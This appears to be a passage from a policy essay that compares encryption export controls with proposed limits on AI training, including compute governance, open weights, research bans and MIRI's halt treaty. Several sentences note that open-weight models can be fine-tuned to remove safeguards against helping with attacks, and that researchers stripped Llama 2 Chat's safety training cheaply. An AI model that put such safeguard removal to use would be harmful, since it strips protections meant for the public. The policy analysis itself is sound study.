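The testers had switched off the outer safeguards of the American closed models to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would have got less help than these figures suggest. Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

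The remedy that ended the dispute over Fable would do little for open-weight models. Anthropic can run a classifier on every request because every request passes through its system. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without a classifier and can train it further to remove its safeguards against helping with attacks. The developer does not see the requests, so it cannot report malicious ones to the government either.

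A government that wants to control open weights therefore has to act before their release. The United States has not tried this. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule applied to closed weights. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May. The export regulations also exempt software that its owner has published. No American licensing rule could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 in China, just as the encryption rules could not stop foreign programmers from writing ciphers.

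### Whether the free-speech rulings protect weights

An American developer who wanted to publish model weights despite a licensing rule would probably cite *Bernstein* and *Junger*, the rulings that treated encryption source code as speech.

The argument for legal protection is that AI researchers publish weights partly to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code, so that others can check their results, look for flaws and study how the model works. Weights are hard to understand without a computer, but so is a digital photograph stored as a list of numbers, and the law protects photographs.

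On the other side, *Bernstein* protected source code because people write and read it. Nobody writes weights, and even specialists can interpret only a little of what they contain. Weights therefore look more like a compiled program, which *Bernstein* did not cover, than like source code. The comparison with photographs is also weaker than it seems. A photograph shows everyone the picture the photographer chose, but a model's answers depend on what each user asks, so it is unclear what message a developer expresses by publishing the weights.

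Even if weights are speech, the government could still restrict them because of what they do, as the DVD case showed. *Junger* also left room for restrictions on national security grounds. The government would have a much stronger case against a model that helped people carry out serious cyberattacks than against a program that copied films, but it would need evidence about that particular model.

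A developer's better argument may be procedural. In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher faulted the encryption rules for lacking firm deadlines and prompt court review. An order like the one to Anthropic, sent by letter without notice or a published standard, would have similar faults if officials used it to stop someone from publishing. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion, so other judges do not have to follow it. Congress could also remove the objection by writing deadlines and court review into the law.

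The rulings apply more clearly to training methods than to weights. Researchers describe these methods in papers and in source code that other people read, the same kind of material that Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. In the United States, MIRI's proposed ban on research into better methods would therefore face a more serious constitutional challenge than a ban on releasing weights. The rulings have little bearing on someone who downloads a model and runs it at home, because both cases concerned the right to publish a program, not the right to use one.

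## How encryption and AI training differ as things to control

The encryption rules tried to control a text that anyone could copy, whereas a limit on AI training would control the use of manufactured chips. Supporters of a limit rely heavily on this difference, which is large for data centres but much smaller for graphics cards that people already own. Some other differences count against a halt.

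| Point | Encryption | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A program that anyone can copy | Chips that a factory has to make |
| Quantity | An instant on any computer | Many chips, or a few for a long time |
| Demand | Every business that went online | A few companies want to train large models, but millions of gamers want the cards |
| Coalition | The United States, with reluctant allies | The United States and China, if they agree |
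| Leaks | Tolerable in small numbers | Possibly fatal, in MIRI's view |
| Research | Fewer than 100 papers a year in the early 1980s, with voluntary review | Tens of thousands of researchers, with compulsory limits |

### Physical and non-physical assets

Vermeer compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He asks whether each one creates security or safety risks, has both military and civilian uses, is expensive to develop competitively, and depends on physical assets that a government can control. All four are true of nuclear technology. Encryption also created risks and had both military and civilian uses, but newcomers could develop it cheaply, and it is the only one of the four that he lists as having no controllable physical asset.

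If dangerous AI continues to need expensive, specialised hardware, Vermeer thinks governments could borrow from nuclear controls. If people can build it easily on general-purpose computers, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and would rely more on norms that scientists and companies agree among themselves, as geneticists did. If the computing power needed to build dangerous AI keeps falling, AI would gradually become less like the nuclear case and more like encryption.

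The nuclear case is encouraging for supporters of a halt. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. Governments lost nuclear secrets and could not get them back, but their controls survived because governments concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, which they could monitor.

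Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also compare chips with uranium but point out where the comparison fails. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to get the uranium, which is the hard part, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough hardware to run it. Chip controls can therefore prevent a dangerous model only until someone finishes training it.

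### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because it is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep other people from using it), quantifiable, and made by few firms. Their evidence is about data centres, and these properties are all weaker for home computers.

| Property | In a data centre | In a home |
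|---|---|---|
| Detectable | 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts | A card draws a few hundred watts, for games or for training |
| Excludable | A supplier can refuse to sell or rent the chips | The owner already has the card |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed | Anyone can look up a card's speed, but nobody has a list of owners |
| Made by few firms | One company makes most advanced chips, on machines from a single supplier | The same is true, but it helps only with cards not yet sold |

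A few companies dominate the production of advanced chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for other firms, and it depended on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. A government that wanted to change the graphics cards on sale in five years' time would need to deal with only a handful of companies. Officials in the 1990s had no such small group to deal with, because anyone who could write a program could make an encryption product.

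A lock against training on new graphics cards would not change the cards already in homes, but the government would be helped by the fact that cards, unlike software, cannot be copied. A million people can use copies of one program, while each card can do only a fixed amount of work. If all new cards had an effective lock, the total capacity of unlocked cards could only shrink. If a tenth of the remaining unlocked cards broke or went out of use each year, about 59% would be left after five years and 35% after ten.

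But if training methods improved threefold a year, the combined capacity of these ageing cards, measured by the models they could train, would still grow 2.7-fold a year, because nine-tenths as many cards would each do three times as much. Locks on new cards would delay dangerous training at home only slightly unless governments also held back research.

Extending controls to home hardware would also make them much broader. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022, a category that includes phone chips. The AI boom has probably raised that share since, but a rule covering every high-end chip would still mostly affect people who have nothing to do with AI training.

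For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware out of many controls. They accept that more and more risky abilities will then become possible on computers that nobody can govern, and they suggest using the time before that happens to build defences. Their paper is therefore good evidence for controlling large data centres, but it does little to show that anyone could control home computers. In 2024 they also called training over many scattered gaming cards technically infeasible, but engineers have since trained models with billions of weights on volunteers' machines.

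Supporters of a halt can fairly answer that they do not need to control home computers yet. The gap in computing power between data centres and home computers may last long enough for governments to set up the rest of the control system.

### Time and hardware

A home computer now encrypts an e-mail in far less than a thousandth of a second, so officials can't learn about it in time to stop it. A training run can take months, which gives a government time to act. A gaming computer that drew 500 watts and trained for a year would use about 4,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity. During that year, the graphics card might fail, a friend might report the owner, or the police might seize a half-trained model that is not yet dangerous.

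This advantage fades quickly once the threshold reaches home computers. Suppose training a dangerous model on a home graphics card takes a year at first. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same training takes four months after one year, about six weeks after two, two weeks after three and less than five days after four. Only one owner has to finish, because everyone else can copy the weights.

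Some dangerous models may never need much computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took less than 10²³ operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report most models only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained on biological data, because such models might help people design biological weapons. MIRI's draft treaty would let someone keep sixteen H100s unregistered, enough to perform 10²³ operations in about ten weeks.

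Altering a finished model is cheaper still. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

These examples are a serious problem for any government that hopes to prevent all AI misuse by limiting computation. They matter less for MIRI's treaty, which is meant to prevent superintelligence. A small model that is very good at one task does not show that a system better than people at every task will fit on a home graphics card.

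### Who wants what the rule forbids

Banks, shops and hospitals needed strong encryption to do business online, so the 1990s controls restricted something a growing part of the economy needed. Vermeer takes this as a warning against policies that set national security against economic strength. Weak encryption also left customers less safe.

Almost nobody needs to train a large AI model at home. If a graphics card could run every game but not train AI models, most owners would never notice. But games and training use much of the same arithmetic, and Nvidia's attempt to block a far more distinctive calculation, cryptocurrency mining, worked only for a while. A government might therefore have to require slower cards or cards with less memory. Gamers, film-makers and engineers would then have a reason to oppose the rule even if they had no interest in AI.

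Software companies, not households, did most to defeat the encryption controls, and companies would lead the opposition to a halt too. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up some benefits of better AI. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so unlike the export rules, a halt would not make anyone's current software worse. This would reassure customers more than investors, who have paid for models that the treaty would forbid.

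### One country or two

American companies complained in the 1990s that encryption controls would lose them customers to foreign competitors. The complaint was credible because other governments did not apply the same rules. A worldwide limit on AI training would largely remove this concern, since no foreign company could legally sell a prohibited model.

Scher and colleagues agree that the United States could achieve little alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody made other countries comply, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two governments to deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, impose sanctions on violators, and disrupt forbidden projects by other means if sanctions fail. The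 United States never had that much leverage over foreign programmers who wrote encryption software, and it did not have its main rival on its side.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this coalition does not exist, but think leaders would act if they understood the risk. Vermeer is less hopeful that people will come to fear AI as they feared nuclear war. People had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the predicted AI catastrophes are much less concrete.

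The draft treaty's inspectors would also have the least power over the United States and China, the two countries most able to cheat. A country that suspects another of hiding a project can ask for a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access to the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection unanimously, and at first the United States and China would be its only members, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, though, and the treaty expects both countries to keep spying on each other.

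Home computers are harder to monitor from abroad, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not a graphics card in a bedroom. If thresholds fell low enough to cover home computers, each government would have to trust the other to police its own citizens.

### How many leaks a control can survive

American intelligence agencies could tolerate some strong encryption abroad, because its use by a few people threatened them far less than its use by millions. A rule that kept strong encryption out of most foreign software was useful even if experts got around it.

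Scher and colleagues do not think a halt can tolerate exceptions in this way, because in their view anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone. If the authorities stop each attempt to build it independently with probability *p*, the chance that they stop all *n* attempts is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of stopping each attempt | All of 5 attempts stopped | All of 100 attempts stopped |
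|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

An encryption rule that stopped 99% of users would have been a great success, but if each of a hundred attempts to build superintelligence had a 1% chance of getting past the controls, at least one would more likely than not succeed and end in disaster.

If a single prohibited training run could kill everyone, governments can justify much stricter enforcement than they could for encryption. But enforcement that falls short of near-perfect is also worth much less. If there were a hundred attempts, raising the share stopped from 50% to 90% would take a huge effort and barely change the outcome.

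The number of attempts matters as much as the rate at which enforcement stops them. While training needs a large data centre, only a few organisations can try, so good but imperfect enforcement helps a lot. The same enforcement would help very little once home computers are enough, because thousands of people could try. A halt is therefore likely to become ineffective at about the same point as it becomes most intrusive.

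Critics can object to MIRI's position that someone who believes one hidden computer could end the human race seems to have every reason to search homes. Scher and colleagues reject such searches and would restrict research instead. To the wider charge that halting AI development invites tyranny, they reply that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good argument against an unregulated race, but a weaker one against plans that would regulate AI development without stopping it.

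The calculation is too pessimistic about MIRI's plan in one respect, because it assumes that every violation would produce a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, so a model trained slightly above the limit would probably not be superintelligent. This margin allows for some mistakes by inspectors, though it shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues also think a halt of only five years might reduce the risk substantially.

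Relying on scientists' norms, as Vermeer suggests for dangerous AI that is easy to build, would leave more room for violations. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, despite his country's rules and many warnings against it. Other researchers had known and had not stopped him. He was sentenced to prison, and the scandal led to a debate about better rules. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a similar violation in AI might kill everyone, leaving no chance to improve the rules afterward.

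Many people reject MIRI's premise. If other AI systems could contain a dangerous one, some leaks would be tolerable, and a control that only delayed most people would be useful, as it was for encryption. But the main justification for extreme enforcement would also be gone. Both sides have to apply the premise consistently when judging whether a leaky control is useful and whether extreme enforcement is justified.

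### Limits on research

In the early 1980s the NSA asked cryptographers to let it see their papers before publication. Scher and colleagues want governments to ban some AI research. The two policies differ in how many people they affect, how much those people agree, and what was already public when the policy began.

There were few cryptographers, and their field was so informal that its 1981 conference published unrefereed papers as a university technical report. Even then, the NSA could not reach everyone. IACR's *Crypto 81 proceedings* list Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, as a speaker from the Weizmann Institute in Israel.

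AI research now involves tens of thousands of people, and the technical report on Google's Gemini 1.5 alone names 1,135 contributors. Supporters of a ban can reply that very few of these people are essential. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who guessed that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

That is a good reason to think governments could stop frontier companies, but a weaker guide to who might invent a method that needs less computing power. According to Sastry and colleagues, the inventors of the transformer used about as much data and computing power as was already available to others. The example shows that an important advance can come from an idea rather than more hardware, though not that a hobbyist could have made it, since the transformer's inventors worked at a large company.

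The cryptographers had also agreed to the review, at least formally. An author could ignore the NSA's advice, and the agency rarely objected to a paper. The review still caused plenty of resentment. Landau wrote that physicists had lost their freedom from government control with Los Alamos, that biologists had lost theirs in 1976 with the rules on genetic engineering, and that it was now the mathematicians' turn. The National Research Council later reported conflicts over review clauses in research contracts, cryptographers' contacts with foreign visitors, and NSA checks on conference talks.

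The obvious weakness of the NSA's scheme was that authors could ignore it. AI researchers would have much less choice. The draft treaty would forbid members to fund, teach or publish banned research, with penalties severe enough to deter people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations and researchers submit their results to the authorities before publication. Automated classifiers could speed up the checks, and employers could install monitoring software. But reviewers would still see only what people submit, and researchers who think a ban is unjust would have a reason to work in secret.

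Scher and colleagues would use money as well as punishment. They cite an international centre, founded in 1994, that kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. Paying a few thousand AI specialists would be cheap compared with what companies spend on chips. Money alone would not persuade them that the danger is real, and Vermeer thinks a moratorium is unlikely to succeed without agreement on that. He notes that even many of the signatories ignored a 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

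The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provides a harsher model than the NSA's review. Under the act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the act a ready precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. But the courts have never settled whether applying the act to private citizens is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

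Scher and colleagues also cite the arms-export rules, which they say held back the private development and use of encryption until 1996. This overstates the rules' effect, since American companies could sell encryption of any strength in the United States and cryptographers continued to publish.

The best argument for a research ban is that, if it started now, it could still prevent the discovery of a way to train a superintelligence on a home computer. Nobody has yet published one, and perhaps nobody has thought of one. The NSA's review, by contrast, came too late, because the methods needed for strong encryption were already in print. The government's failure to restrict RSA, which Sastry and colleagues cite as an example of how hard algorithms are to govern, is therefore weak evidence about a ban imposed before the discovery.

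*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that companies increasingly keep new training methods secret for commercial reasons. A government could build on that secrecy, but it would not know exactly what it was trying to contain. Thousands of employees know unpublished methods, and a halt would put many of them out of work. The same paper says that companies probably neglect protecting these methods even more than they neglect protecting model weights.

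The comparison of numbers also depends on people doing the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They admitted that checking what people use a model for is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. The more research AI systems can do, the less it helps to know where the human experts work. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, and some of those models run on home computers.
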